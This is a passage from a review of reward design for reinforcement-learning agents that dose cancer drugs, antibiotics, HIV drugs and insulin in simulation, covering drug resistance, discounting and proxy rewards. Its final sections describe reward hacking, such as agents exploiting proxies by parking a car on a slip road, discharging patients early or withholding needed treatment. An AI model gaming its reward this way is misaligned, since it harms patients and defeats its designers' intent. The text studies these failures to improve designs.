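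In this tumour model, the agent has little opportunity to exploit the bonus. The first virtual patient starts at 0.75 of capacity and progresses at 0.90. His cells grow at 0.027 per day and do not die naturally, so without treatment he progresses after

ln[(0.90/0.10) / (0.75/0.25)] / 0.027 = ln 3 / 0.027 ≈ 41 days.

Never treating him would earn about 6 points, whereas continuous treatment for 450 days earns about 45.

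The agent cannot simply add breaks to a working schedule either. In this patient, the drug shrinks the sensitive population half as fast as it regrows, so undoing one untreated day takes two treated days. While the tumour is mostly sensitive, any schedule that keeps its size within bounds leaves about a third of days untreated. The bonus therefore averages roughly 0.017 a day under both AT50 and the agent's own policy. The agent can collect much more of it only by delaying progression for longer, which is what the designers wanted.

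Patients whose cancer cells also die naturally can take longer breaks, which gives the agent more room to trade time to progression for time off treatment. Badly timed breaks can still bring progression much sooner. Ma and colleagues simulated seven patients, using the same fits to trial records as Gallagher and colleagues. Patient 12 lasted 924 days before progression on continuous treatment but only 56 on a fixed pattern of 30 days on and 30 days off. Ma and colleagues trained an agent that could choose any treatment length, and its median time to progression exceeded that of the best fixed rule in all seven patients. The bonus does not appear to have shortened these patients' time to progression.

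The same reward could favour never treating a slower-growing tumour. If a tumour took 700 days to progress untreated and 1,000 days on continuous treatment, never treating would score 105 and continuous treatment 100. The weights are safe only for tumours that grow quickly when left alone, so anyone who reuses them for another cancer would have to check them again.

The bonus may not be necessary. Xie and colleagues give their agent one point for each month before progression and nothing for sparing the drug. In 1,000 virtual patients, with perfectly accurate PSA readings, the agent still treated in only 30.3% of months, close to the 28.7% under AT50. Mean progression-free time was 50.35 months under the agent, 29.58 under AT50 and 15.81 under continuous treatment. In this model, sensitive cells compete strongly with resistant ones, so breaks in treatment delay progression, and an agent rewarded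 only for time before progression learns to schedule them.

The results of that study depended heavily on how progression was defined. Xie and colleagues count growth past 120% of the starting size whether or not the patient is on the drug, but they also tried counting it only during treatment. Their set-up requires treatment at the first visit and whenever PSA is at or above its pretreatment level. Under the alternative definition, time to progression was 53.79 months with a rule that withheld the drug at every other visit, exactly the same as with the trained agents, and 52.60 months with AT50. Because growth during breaks no longer counted as progression, adapting treatment to PSA brought almost no benefit.

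### The threshold the agent learned

To see what their network was doing, Gallagher and colleagues plotted its probability of treating against tumour size and found an S-shaped curve. The network was almost certain to treat when the tumour was above 83% of its starting size, and mostly paused treatment below that. The team then replaced the network with a rule that treated only above this threshold, and found that raising or lowering the threshold shortened time to progression. With a lower threshold, treatment removes more of the sensitive cells that hold back the resistant ones. With a higher one, the tumour may pass the progression limit before the next decision.

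The best threshold depends on how often the agent decides. An agent that checks monthly has to start treating earlier than one that checks daily, which can let the tumour come close to the limit. An agent trained on frequent decisions treated too little when the team had it decide less often, because its policy did not allow for enough tumour growth between decisions. The tumour progressed while the drug could still have controlled it, which the team calls premature progression.

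Premature progression also explains why the agent failed on faster-growing tumours. The team trained an agent on a simulation of patient 25 from the trial records, then changed the simulated tumour. The agent coped well with a different initial share of resistant cells or a different growth penalty for resistance, but it did worse than AT50 when the rate of natural cell death was slightly lower or the tumour started further below its carrying capacity. Both of these changes make the tumour regrow faster during a treatment break. A policy meant to keep a drug effective can therefore fail a patient by waiting too long to use it. The reward partly encourages this because it includes no term for keeping the tumour a safe distance from the limit.

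Late appointments caused the same failure. In the supplement, the agent for patient 25 was trained to make decisions every 30 days. Time to progression fell by more than a fifth once the interval exceeded 42 days, or once random delays averaged only five days. Random delays do more damage because a long break may not be followed by an equally long stretch of treatment.

Training on several patients made the policy more robust. Gallagher and colleagues retrained an existing network on all seven patients, picking one at random for each round without telling the agent which. The new agent treated at a smaller tumour size, which protected the patients with fast-growing tumours. It tolerated fixed intervals of up to 97 days and random delays averaging nearly four weeks. But it did significantly worse on patient 25 than the agent trained on him alone, because the lower threshold left fewer drug-sensitive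 cells to compete with resistant ones.

This protection covers little beyond the range of patients used in training. The team trained another agent on ten synthetic patients and tested it on the seven patients. It matched or beat AT50 for six but failed on patient 12, whose cells have an unusually low natural death rate. According to the supplement, each agent worked only for patients whose relative death rate was at least as high as the lowest in its training set.

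The team also tested an already trained agent on two tumour models it had not seen before. In a model of prostate stem cells, it delayed progression for 2,841 days, against 2,123 under AT50. In a second prostate cancer model, it delayed progression for 1,506 days, against 1,119 under AT50, and used 93% less drug. The stem-cell result is probably the better evidence, because the second model defined progression by the resistant cells alone. Regrowth of sensitive cells during a treatment break therefore did not count as progression, which favours a policy that seldom treats.

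### Five steps to a personal threshold

A general policy gives up some performance on each patient, but a doctor meeting a new patient does not know enough about his tumour to train a specialised one. Gallagher and colleagues propose a way around this in five steps:

1. The patient completes one ordinary cycle of AT50 while doctors record his tumour burden.
2. Researchers fit the tumour model to that cycle.
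3. They retrain the general agent on the fitted model, which took about 20 minutes on a laptop.
4. They extract the tumour size at which the retrained agent switches between pausing and treating.
5. The doctor uses that threshold for the rest of the treatment.

The doctor could follow a tumour-size threshold instead of the neural network. For patient 12, the doctor would treat when the tumour is above 73% of its original size and pause when it is below. The thresholds for the seven patients ranged from 73% to 100%, and following them worked about as well as following the network. In simulation, patient 25 gained 2.3 years compared with staying on AT50. The team also reports that all seven patients did at least as well as they had in the real trial, but this compares simulated times with recorded ones, and the trial defined progression differently.

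One cycle contains very little information about resistance, because resistant cells are so few at that stage that the sensitive ones determine almost the whole curve. The team estimated only the tumour's initial size and natural death rate from the cycle, and used averages from earlier patients for the resistant share and the growth penalty. For some patients, the fitted model later departed from the records. Gallagher and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since the best policy depends mainly on how fast the tumour regrows, and their sensitivity tests support that within the model. But the personal threshold therefore reflects the patient's growth rate much more than his resistance, and a patient with unusually many resistant cells would get the same threshold as one with few.

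### Shorter courses between visits

Ma and colleagues combined a single threshold with courses that can end before the next monthly visit. Their headline gain of 402 days is for patient 25, measured against the best single-threshold rule with full 30-day courses. Gains over other schedules are larger:

| Schedule for simulated patient 25 | Days to progression | Gain from the 19-day rule |
|---|---|---|
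| Continuous treatment | 1,076 | 1,891 |
| 30 days on, 30 days off | 1,261 | 1,706 |
| AT50 | 1,844 | 1,123 |
| Best threshold, 30-day courses | 2,565 | 402 |
| Best threshold, 19-day courses | 2,967 | – |

The gain of 1,123 days over AT50 comes from both the shorter course and tuning. Ma and colleagues searched for the threshold and course length that suited this patient best, while AT50 kept its standard thresholds. When they also tuned the size at which AT50 resumes treatment, AT50 lasted about 2,116 days. The comparison with 30-day courses is the fairest because both rules had tuned thresholds. In that comparison, the other six patients gained much less.

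A tuned threshold also leaves little room for error. For patient 25, the best threshold was 99% of the starting size, and setting it even slightly too high sharply reduced the time to progression. Late appointments had a similar effect. A lower threshold allowed for average delays of up to about a week but achieved less than the maximum gain. For general use, the team suggests 14 days of treatment in every 30. Across a range of simulated growth rates, courses of 10 to 20 days had a median advantage of 123 to 183 days over full 30-day courses.

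The agent that could choose any course length reached a median of 3,147 days for patient 25, 180 more than the best fixed rule. The reward for time led it to favour three-day courses while the tumour was below its starting size and longer ones as the tumour grew: about seven days at 105% of the starting size, 16 days above 110%, and 23 days near the 120% limit. A doctor might hesitate to let a tumour grow that far because of the risk of metastasis, which neither the reward nor the tumour model includes.

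### A charge for tumour burden and drug exposure

Kidane, Motayed and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning*, charge for the tumour throughout treatment as well as at the end. They took the reward from optimal control, a branch of mathematics that finds the course of action with the lowest total cost when the equations are known. Their simulated tumour has 21 cell types, ranging from most sensitive to most resistant, and the dose can vary from 0 to 3 over ten years. The agent tries to minimise

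J = α·N(T) + ∫ (β·N(t) + γu(t)) dt

where N(t) lists the sizes of the 21 populations at time t, u(t) is the dose, and T is the end of treatment. The first term is the terminal cost. The integral adds up a running charge for tumour burden and another for drug exposure, which stands in for toxicity. The base weights are α = 500, β = 400 and γ = 4,000.

With these weights, and time measured in years, a cell that remains at the end incurs the same penalty as a cell that persists for 500/400 = 1.25 years. The terminal penalty therefore represents about 15 months of further disease, which may be too little if the remaining resistant cells would affect the patient for longer. Leaving aside later effects, an extra unit of dose is worth giving only if it removes at least ten units of tumour over the same period. In principle, α and β could penalise the more resistant types more heavily, but Kidane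 and colleagues give a single base value for each parameter, so resistant and sensitive cells apparently incur the same penalty.

The team trained two agents, one that picks from seven dose levels and one that can set any dose in the range. For comparison, they calculated an optimal fixed schedule for a patient whose parameters are known exactly. That schedule shrank the tumour by 87.7%, the seven-level agent by 86.9%, and the continuous-dose agent by 89.1%. Kidane and colleagues suggest that the continuous-dose agent could respond to the current state of the simulated tumour during treatment, which a fixed schedule cannot do. They do not conclude that it beat the true optimum, and final shrinkage is in any case only one part of the objective.

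These policies look very different from adaptive therapy with long breaks. Total drug use was 26.7 to 27.5 out of a possible 30, so the agents gave around 90% of the maximum dose on average. The tumour model helps to explain this, because heavy dosing is much less risky when every cell type responds to the drug. At the maximum dose, the drug kills even the most resistant cells at a rate of 1.125 a year, and they divide at only 0.5, so their numbers fall. In Gallagher and colleagues' model, the drug has no effect on resistant cells.

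The team then tested both agents on 100 virtual patients, whose growth rates and drug sensitivities varied by up to 10% in either direction. The continuous-dose agent shrank tumours by 84.1% on average and the seven-level agent by 82.8%. Kidane and colleagues describe a trade-off between average effect and consistency, because the seven-level agent varied less from patient to patient. It was more consistent mainly in dose, with a 95% confidence interval for mean total dose of ±0.23, compared with ±0.40 for the continuous-dose agent. The intervals for tumour shrinkage were ±0.61 and ±0.67 percentage points. More predictable doses might help a hospital plan, but patients would see little difference in how reliably their tumours shrank.

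Both agents receive the exact size of all 21 populations at every step, which Kidane and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. If the weights are equal across cell types, the reward can be computed from just the total tumour burden, which a clinic can estimate, and the dose, which it can record. The policy still requires the size of each population, so the team proposes to work next on estimating these sizes from the few noisy measurements a clinic can make.

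## What happens when the objective leaves out later resistance

Xie and colleagues' agent learned to spare the drug without any penalty for resistance, because resistance shortened the time for which it earned reward. A reward can therefore do without a resistance term, provided that the harm resistance does later still lowers the agent's score. Designers can leave that harm out of the objective in four ways:

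- The reward has no term for resistance, so the agent learns about it only through later treatments that fail.
- The later harm barely counts, because the discount factor shrinks it or because it falls after the episode (one simulated run from start to finish) has ended.
- The harm falls on patients whom the reward does not count, such as those of another hospital.
- The simulator contains no resistance, so no schedule can cause any during training.

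A penalty for resistance can make up for heavy discounting, a short episode or patients the objective leaves out. It has no effect in a simulator that doesn't model resistance, because the penalty would always be zero. The evidence for this comes from simulated patients and a mathematical model of how doctors prescribe, not from trials.

### One prescription for a low-risk patient

An invented example shows how much these omissions can matter. A patient has mild symptoms and would probably recover without an antibiotic. Giving one adds 0.2 to the agent's reward now. It also makes resistance slightly more common, so the drug fails more often in later patients and the reward falls by 0.01 at every later step. (Real resistance may fade when doctors prescribe less, so a permanent loss is a simplification.)

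With a discount factor γ, the later losses add up to

0.01 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ).

The agent treats if this total is less than 0.2, which happens when the discount factor γ is below 20/21, or about 0.952. At γ = 0.9, the entire future loss counts for 0.09, so the agent treats. Yet over the next 100 steps, later patients would lose a total of 1.0, five times what the first patient gained.

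An explicit resistance term can correct this. If the designer subtracted 0.12 from the reward when the drug is prescribed, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would weigh a gain of 0.2 against a loss of 0.21 and withhold the drug. The term imposes an immediate penalty for a later loss that discounting had made too small to affect the agent's decision.

Now suppose half of the loss falls on another hospital's patients and the reward counts only the agent's own patients. The agent then loses 0.005 per step and treats at any discount factor up to 40/41, or about 0.976. At a discount factor of 0.96, it would give the drug, though it would withhold it if the reward covered both hospitals. If ten hospitals share the loss equally and the reward still covers only one, the limit rises to about 0.995.

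Removing the discount factor does not solve the problem if the episode ends too soon. With n steps left after the current one, the loss is 0.01 × n, so the agent treats whenever fewer than 20 steps remain, or fewer than 40 if half the loss falls elsewhere. It can do this only if it can tell from its observations how many steps remain. Otherwise it has to use the same rule throughout, and in an episode of 40 steps or fewer, always treating scores better than never treating because, on average, fewer than 20 steps follow each decision, too few for the harm to outweigh the benefit.

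The designer could train on episodes much longer than the period of interest, or add a terminal penalty for the resistance remaining at the end, like the terminal penalties for tumours. To set that penalty, someone has to estimate how long people will keep needing the drug.

### Discount factors and step length

A discount factor means little without the length of the step. The table gives the weight of a reward or loss two years away.

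| Discount factor | Daily steps (730) | Monthly steps (24) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 48% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 0.07% | 79% |

The same discount factor can give later resistance very different weights in two papers if their time steps differ. At 0.99, resistance that appears in two years counts for almost nothing if the agent decides every day, but counts heavily if it decides every month. To shorten the steps from a month to a day without changing how much the future counts, a designer would have to raise the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.9997.

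### An antibiotic simulator with no penalty for resistance

*abx_amr_simulator* (Lee and Blumberg, 2026) presents software in which an agent prescribes antibiotics to a stream of simulated patients. Each decision concerns a patient who may not have a bacterial infection, whereas Weaver and colleagues' drug-cycling agents treated one bacterial population. The agent observes estimates, such as the probability of infection, and either chooses an antibiotic or withholds treatment.

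Lee and Blumberg call their model of resistance a leaky balloon. Each prescription raises a hidden pressure for that antibiotic, and the pressure leaks away when prescribing falls. An S-shaped curve converts the pressure into a resistance level, which is the probability that a new infection will resist the drug. Users can set how steeply resistance rises, how fast it decays, and whether prescribing one antibiotic also raises resistance to another (cross-resistance).

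The reward at each step is

R = (1 − λ) × R(individual) + λ × R(community).

The individual part scores what happens to current patients, including successful treatment, failed treatment and side effects. The community part penalises high resistance to any of the antibiotics. The weight λ runs from 0, where only clinical results count, to 1, where only resistance counts and an agent could do best by never prescribing.

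In May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* reported experiments with this simulator in which λ was always 0. The experiments tested whether agents would preserve the antibiotics without any penalty for resistance in three scenarios: one antibiotic, two without cross-resistance, and two with it.

The team compared two main designs. A flat agent chooses the treatment for each patient directly. In a hierarchical agent, a trained "manager" chooses one of several prescribing rules to apply at each step. People wrote these rules in advance, nine for the single-antibiotic scenario and 15 for the others, and training does not change them. The team also gave some agents a memory of earlier observations. It trained 20 copies of each agent and ran each copy three times.

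For comparison, a fixed "greedy" rule calculates the expected net benefit of each antibiotic for the current patient, prescribes the best one if its benefit is positive, and otherwise withholds treatment. The rule ignores the future, but rising resistance still limits prescribing because it lowers the expected benefit. Once that benefit reaches zero, the rule withholds the drug until some of the resistance has decayed. With one patient per step and accurate information, resistance settled near 0.33 for every antibiotic. At that level, the rule calculates almost no expected benefit to the patient from a prescription, so most of the drug's value has already been lost.

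### What the agents learned

The table shows the median total reward when all patients were alike, each with a 70% chance of infection. Higher is better, and a negative total means the penalties outweighed the benefits.

| Information and policy | One antibiotic | Two, no cross-resistance | Two, cross-resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: greedy rule | −218.5 | −123.8 | −154.4 |
| Accurate: hierarchical agent | −209.4 | −95.5 | −126.4 |
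| Degraded: hierarchical agent | −215.2 | −102.7 | −138.9 |
| Degraded: hierarchical agent with memory | −206.2 | −100.4 | −126.8 |

With accurate information, the hierarchical agents kept resistance well below the greedy rule's level and earned more clinical reward in all three scenarios. The gain was only about 9 points with one antibiotic, but 28 points in each of the other two scenarios. Planning ahead matters more with two antibiotics because an agent can use one while resistance to the other decays.

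The degraded information was a resistance reading that arrived only every 90 steps, with random error and a bias that made resistance look 0.2 lower than it was. The hierarchical agents performed only slightly worse with it. With one antibiotic, the agent with memory did slightly better than the memoryless agent did with accurate readings. Poorer information cannot improve the best possible policy, so this three-point difference probably reflects chance variation in training.

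The same bias would distort the reward if a user set λ above 0, because Lee and Blumberg calculate the community penalty from observed resistance, including any errors in the surveillance data. The penalty for each prescription would then be too small.

Flat agents received the same clinical reward but did much worse. With one antibiotic, they found workable policies, although the resistance level varied widely between training runs. With two, they did poorly even when they could observe everything, and when information was degraded, the greedy rule beat the memoryless flat agent. The flat agents had also learned to prescribe mostly just after each resistance update, then cut back as the resistance reading became outdated. The team attributes the flat agents' failure to the difficulty of connecting a prescription with harm that appears many steps later.

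### Withholding treatment from low-risk patients

The hierarchical agents improved most when patients differed in infection risk. In the next experiment, half the patients were high-risk, with an average infection probability of 0.84, and half were low-risk, with an average of 0.56, so the population average was still 0.7. The team gave the agents and the greedy rule either accurate risks or risks that exaggerated or understated the difference between the groups.

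| Perceived risk and policy | One antibiotic | Two, no cross-resistance | Two, cross-resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: greedy rule | −269.8 | −129.4 | −175.7 |
| Accurate: hierarchical agent | −179.3 | +14.8 | −32.9 |
| Exaggerated: greedy rule | −205.8 | −40.5 | −81.6 |
| Exaggerated: hierarchical agent | −174.8 | +33.4 | −19.5 |
| Compressed: greedy rule | −270.8 | −138.2 | −185.7 |
| Compressed: hierarchical agent | −184.4 | −9.9 | −38.0 |

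The paper reports that the hierarchical agent improved by 114.5% with two antibiotics and no cross-resistance. That percentage is hard to interpret because the total went from negative to positive. Accurate risk information raised the agent's total by 110 points in that scenario, 93 with cross-resistance and 30 with one antibiotic.

The agents achieved this by treating high-risk patients and withholding antibiotics from almost all low-risk ones. On average, 56% of the low-risk patients had a bacterial infection, so most of the untreated patients had an illness that an antibiotic might have cured. A doctor might refuse to allow this, whatever the total reward. In the agents' reward, the benefit to later patients of a drug that still worked outweighed the harm to those left untreated.

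Exaggerated risks improved the scores further, which surprised the team. The greedy rule gained 89 points with two antibiotics and no cross-resistance because it underestimated low-risk patients' chance of infection and treated fewer of them. It must therefore have been prescribing too much when given the true risks, even by a purely clinical measure. The hierarchical agent also gained, although exaggeration gave it no new information. Perhaps the thresholds in the hand-written rules suited the distorted risks better than the true ones.

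In the hardest setting, the team combined late and noisy resistance readings with noisy patient information, more varied patients and ten patients per step instead of one. The greedy rule drove resistance towards 100%, while the hierarchical agents kept it low, with more successful treatments and fewer failures. The team suspects that the greedy rule failed because of the higher patient volume. With one patient per step, the rule makes 90 prescribing decisions between resistance updates, and with ten it makes 900. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much volume contributed.

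### Does the agent need a penalty?

The stewardship team concludes that suitably designed agents can learn far-sighted prescribing without an explicit penalty for resistance. Its experiments support this for a single prescriber in this simulator. They do not show that an agent will preserve a drug when its objective leaves out the harm from resistance, because setting λ to 0 did not remove that harm from the objective. The same agent treated every later patient, so each infection that resisted treatment lowered its own reward. It corresponds to the agent in the worked example that loses the full 0.01 of reward at every later step.

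*Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* acknowledges that a single prescriber with information about everyone is unrealistic. Colman, Krockow and colleagues (2019), in *Medical prescribing and antibiotic resistance*, instead modelled many doctors who each try to get the best results for their own patients. Their model uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

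In the model, q is the share of patients with symptoms who receive antibiotics. Resistance rises with use, so an infected patient who takes the drug faces q times the risk of serious illness that an untreated one faces. If half of all patients receive antibiotics, treatment halves the risk. At any q below 1, a doctor who considers only the current patient should therefore prescribe. When all doctors do this, q reaches 1 and the drug no longer helps anyone. If they all treated half of their patients instead, there would be a quarter less serious illness.

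Colman and colleagues assume that doctors ignore wider and longer-term effects, though many real doctors consider them. They also assume that antibiotics have no important side effects, so their doctors have no reason to stop prescribing before the drug is useless. The greedy rule in the simulator stopped at a resistance level near 0.33 because its calculated net benefit reached zero there. Still, the conflict between doctors does not depend on those details. It arises because each doctor gets all the benefit of a prescription for their own patients but only a small part of the harm.

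Hospitals share resistance in much the same way. *The relative importance of large problems far away versus small problems*, which concerns England, notes that patients often pick up resistant bacteria in one hospital and carry them to another, sometimes after time at home. Neighbouring hospitals' resistance rates therefore depend on each other. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* classes the effectiveness of antimicrobials as a common-pool resource, one that many people draw on and can use up. According to *Economic and Behavioral Influencers of Vaccination and Antimicrobial Use*, game-theoretic work predicts that without coordination, more hospitals will rely on others' spending on infection control as the network grows. That work is about infection control, but an agent trained on one hospital's results would have a similar incentive when prescribing.

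Raising the discount factor would do little to fix this, because the agent would still ignore most of the harm. The designer could include other hospitals' patients in the reward, or use a community penalty large enough to stand in for them. Lee and Blumberg plan to add several communities, with patients who move between them and agents that see only local data. Training those agents with λ at 0 would be a much harder test of whether clinical reward is enough.

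The hand-written rules also limit what the result shows. Each rule calculated expected benefits and applied a threshold, so the manager only had to learn which thresholds worked best over time. It did so from clinical reward alone, but people had written the cautious rules it chose from. Flat agents with the same reward and no such rules failed with two antibiotics. A penalty might have helped them by making the harm affect their reward sooner, and rerunning the experiments with λ above 0 would test this.

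The leaky balloon model also makes mistakes easier to undo than they may be in reality. In the model, resistance always decays once prescribing falls, but the stewardship paper acknowledges that real resistance may be partly or fully irreversible. The team plans to add a baseline level of resistance that persists even after long restrictions on a drug. An agent would then have to avoid some mistakes, because waiting would no longer reverse them.

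### An HIV agent whose virus could not become resistant

In *Incorporating causal factors into reinforcement learning for dynamic treatment regimes in HIV*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to treat simulated HIV patients. It made a decision every five days with a discount factor of 0.85, so a reward one year away counted for about seven millionths of an immediate one. The agent could give either, both or neither of two drugs. One, a reverse transcriptase inhibitor, stops the virus from copying its genetic material into DNA, and the other, a protease inhibitor, stops new virus particles from becoming infectious. After 300 simulated patients, the agent had learned to give both drugs continuously for the full 600 days, which at first looks like short-sighted overuse that would lead to drug resistance.

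In *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV*, Ernst, Stan and colleagues (2006) had used the same disease model, reward and five-day steps, but with a discount factor of 0.98, so a reward one year away keeps about 23% of its value. Their agent learned to take some breaks from treatment and to stop both drugs permanently after about 380 days. By then, the simulated immune system could control the virus without drugs.

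The difference cannot be due to drug resistance, because the simulator does not include it. The equations in Yu and colleagues' appendix track two kinds of healthy cell, two kinds of infected cell, one immune response and a single virus population. The drugs affect the virus as strongly on day 600 as on day 1. The model comes from *Dynamic Multidrug Therapies for HIV* (Adams, Banks and colleagues, 2004), which describes resistance as a serious clinical problem and mentions another HIV model that allows mutation, but leaves resistance out of its own model.

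It isn't clear that continuous treatment with two drugs carries a greater risk of resistance than a schedule with breaks. Yu and colleagues note that doctors combine HIV drugs to inhibit resistant strains, and Adams and colleagues warn that resistance can emerge when patients take their drugs irregularly. The breaks in Ernst and colleagues' schedule might therefore carry their own risk of resistance in a real patient. This simulator cannot show harm from resistance under either schedule, so a doctor cannot use it to determine which one would keep the drugs working longer.

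The two studies may instead show how discounting can hide a delayed benefit. The reward at each step is 1,000 times the immune-cell count, minus a tenth of the virus count and a penalty for each drug. The drug-free healthy state has an immune-cell count of 353,108, so its reward is about 353 million per step. On continuous treatment, the cell counts that Yu and colleagues report give a reward of only about 30,000. They report a reward of about 3,800, which does not match those counts. At a discount factor of 0.85, the healthy state's reward is worth less than 30,000 received now if it is more than about 290 days away, and less than 3,800 if it is more than about 350 days away. At a discount factor of 0.98, the limit for 30,000 is more than six years.

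Ernst and colleagues' schedule took 380 days to reach the point where treatment could stop, so a discount factor of 0.85 may have given an agent little incentive to find it. This calculation is rough because the immune response, and with it the reward, may have grown well before the drugs stopped.

Yu and colleagues attribute the continuous schedule to the fixed drug strengths, a reward that simplifies the disease too much, and a learning method that explored too little. They do not mention the discount factor. The drug strengths and the reward cannot be the whole explanation, because Ernst and colleagues used the same ones and still reached the drug-free state. Too little exploration could be. Ernst and colleagues chose 15% of treatments at random after the first round, followed each patient for 1,000 days instead of 600, and used a different learning method. Yu and colleagues' improved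 algorithm learned faster, needing fewer than 50 simulated patients instead of about 100, but it arrived at the same continuous schedule. Rerunning it with a discount factor of 0.98 would show how much the discounting mattered.

A simulator for studying resistance must include virus that the drugs can fail to control. *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) uses such a model, with daily steps and two treatments. It tracks four types of virus: one that responds to both treatments, two that are each resistant to one treatment, and one that is highly resistant to both. Each type can be absent or present at a low, medium or high level, which makes 256 combinations, plus a state for death. The paper calculates when to test a patient and which treatment to give, without training an agent by trial and error. An agent trained on this model could encounter a drug that no longer works,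 but the model's costs cover only one patient's lost productivity, treatment, tests and death, so they would leave out harm to anyone whom that patient infects with resistant virus.

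## Proxy rewards and how treatment agents exploit them

A reward can cover the right patients over the right period and still measure the wrong thing. Designers usually have to reward a proxy, such as a blood marker, an organ score or a bill. The proxy may track patients' health well under ordinary treatment, but if some treatment improves the proxy without helping the patient, training will push the agent towards that treatment. The experiments in this section simulate insulin dosing and other tasks without drug resistance, so applying their results to resistance is an inference.

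### What clinical measures leave out

Survival is an obvious outcome to reward. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, report that some agents for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, received +100 if the patient lived and −100 if not. This reward is simple and unambiguous, but the agent gets only one number for a whole course of treatment and cannot tell from it which doses mattered. Where few patients die, nearly every record carries the same reward, so the agent needs many records to learn from. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, object that many healthcare agents still use rewards such as in-hospital mortality, which ignore long-term function, cost and quality of life. In-hospital mortality also counts a patient who goes home and dies a week later as a survivor.

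A clinical score gives earlier feedback. The SOFA score, for example, grades how badly a patient's organs are failing, but it is only a partial measure of recovery and depends heavily on how ill the patient was to begin with. Riachi and colleagues describe an agent that decided when to order blood tests, with a penalty for rising SOFA scores in its reward. Ordering a test cannot by itself change how well someone's organs work. But doctors may test their sickest patients most often, and those patients' scores may stay high, so the records can make frequent testing look harmful. (A sepsis agent with a SOFA-based reward recommended lighter treatment for the sickest patients, though gaps in its records may explain that.)

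Designers can add early feedback without changing which policy is best. They choose any function Φ of the patient's state, such as minus the SOFA score, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over a course of n steps, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends, leaving γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If the designer sets Φ to zero at the final state, only −Φ(first state) remains, which treatment cannot change. Riachi and colleagues point out that neither the SOFA rewards for sepsis nor a reward built on a patient's predicted risk of death has this form.

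For drug resistance, Φ could be minus the number of resistant cells in the simulator. The agent would then get an early signal when a dose increased their number, without learning to withhold the drug just to keep that number down. But because this method doesn't change the best policy, it cannot make up for a horizon that is too short or a discount factor that is too low.

An agent rewarded for shorter hospital stays can earn that reward by discharging patients before they have recovered, so the reward would also have to count readmissions and deaths after discharge. Length of stay is still an appealing measure because hospitals already record it and shorter stays save money.

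The usual proxies for resistance also have gaps. Laboratory results, for instance, depend on which patients doctors test. If doctors mostly send samples after a first antibiotic has failed, the results overstate resistance among patients in general, and if they stop sending samples, resistance seems to disappear. The last column of the table lists possibilities rather than findings.

| Proxy | What it can miss | How an agent could exploit it |
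|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Deaths after discharge, disability, pain | Discharge patients who are likely to die |
| Organ-failure score | Whether the infection still responds to drugs | Improve the score for a day or two at the expense of later recovery |
| Length of stay | Whether the patient was ready to leave | Discharge patients early |
| Bacterial growth rate | Which drugs would still work on the survivors | Give whatever slows growth most today, even if it breeds resistance to the next drug |
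| PSA | The share of resistant cells | Keep PSA low with continuous dosing until mostly resistant cells remain |
| Resistance in laboratory samples | Infections that nobody samples, and recent changes | Favour drugs or patients that the laboratory rarely tests |

### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty proxies into three kinds. The treatment examples here are invented.

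- Wrong weights: the proxy includes everything that matters but gets the relative importance wrong. A chemotherapy reward might charge so little for nerve damage that the agent accepts permanent numbness for a slightly smaller tumour.
- Wrong concept: the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea. Tumour shrinkage might stand for control of the disease, but a small tumour made up of resistant cells is not under control.
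- Too narrow a scope: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, period or group. A hospital might count resistant infections on its own wards but not those its patients carry elsewhere.

These types of error can overlap, but telling them apart helps a designer choose a repair. The designer can fix wrong weights by changing numbers, but needs to measure something different if the concept is wrong, or widen the scope if it is too narrow.

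Pan and colleagues built nine such proxies across four simulators: road traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained each agent on a proxy, then scored it on a true objective that it had never received. To see what happens as agents become more capable, they enlarged the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tasks they also trained for longer, allowed finer actions or supplied more accurate observations.

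For five of the nine proxies, performance on the true objective got worse as the networks grew. These were three of the four proxies with the wrong concept, one of the four with the wrong weights, and the only one with too narrow a scope. Nine proxies are too few to show which kind is most dangerous, and the count depends on how the team increased capability. For example, larger networks did not lower the true score for the video-game proxy with the wrong weights, but longer training eventually did.

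In four of the five cases, the drop was sudden. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, while the true objective included average commuting time. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road permanently, so average speed rose but the stopped car never finished its commute. This change would have been hard to predict from the small networks' scores.

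The COVID-19 task is closer to medicine. Its proxy counted health and economic costs but left out the political cost of restrictions. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse on the true objective because the public would have faced restrictions before seeing much illness. The "true objective" in these experiments is also a formula that researchers chose, and some public health officials might prefer the larger network's policy.

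### Insulin doses and hospital bills

In the insulin task, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes eats meals and wears a glucose monitor. Every five minutes, the agent observes the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for lowering a medical measure of glucose risk. Their true objective was to minimize the expected cost of insulin and hospital visits for a patient who cannot easily afford treatment.

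Larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin. The team priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) at $1,350, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. The bill rose gradually, without a sudden change in behaviour. Many doctors would call this outcome a success, and it counts as misalignment only from the point of view of someone for whom cost comes first. (The paper's summary table lists minimising health risk as the objective, which conflicts with this description.)

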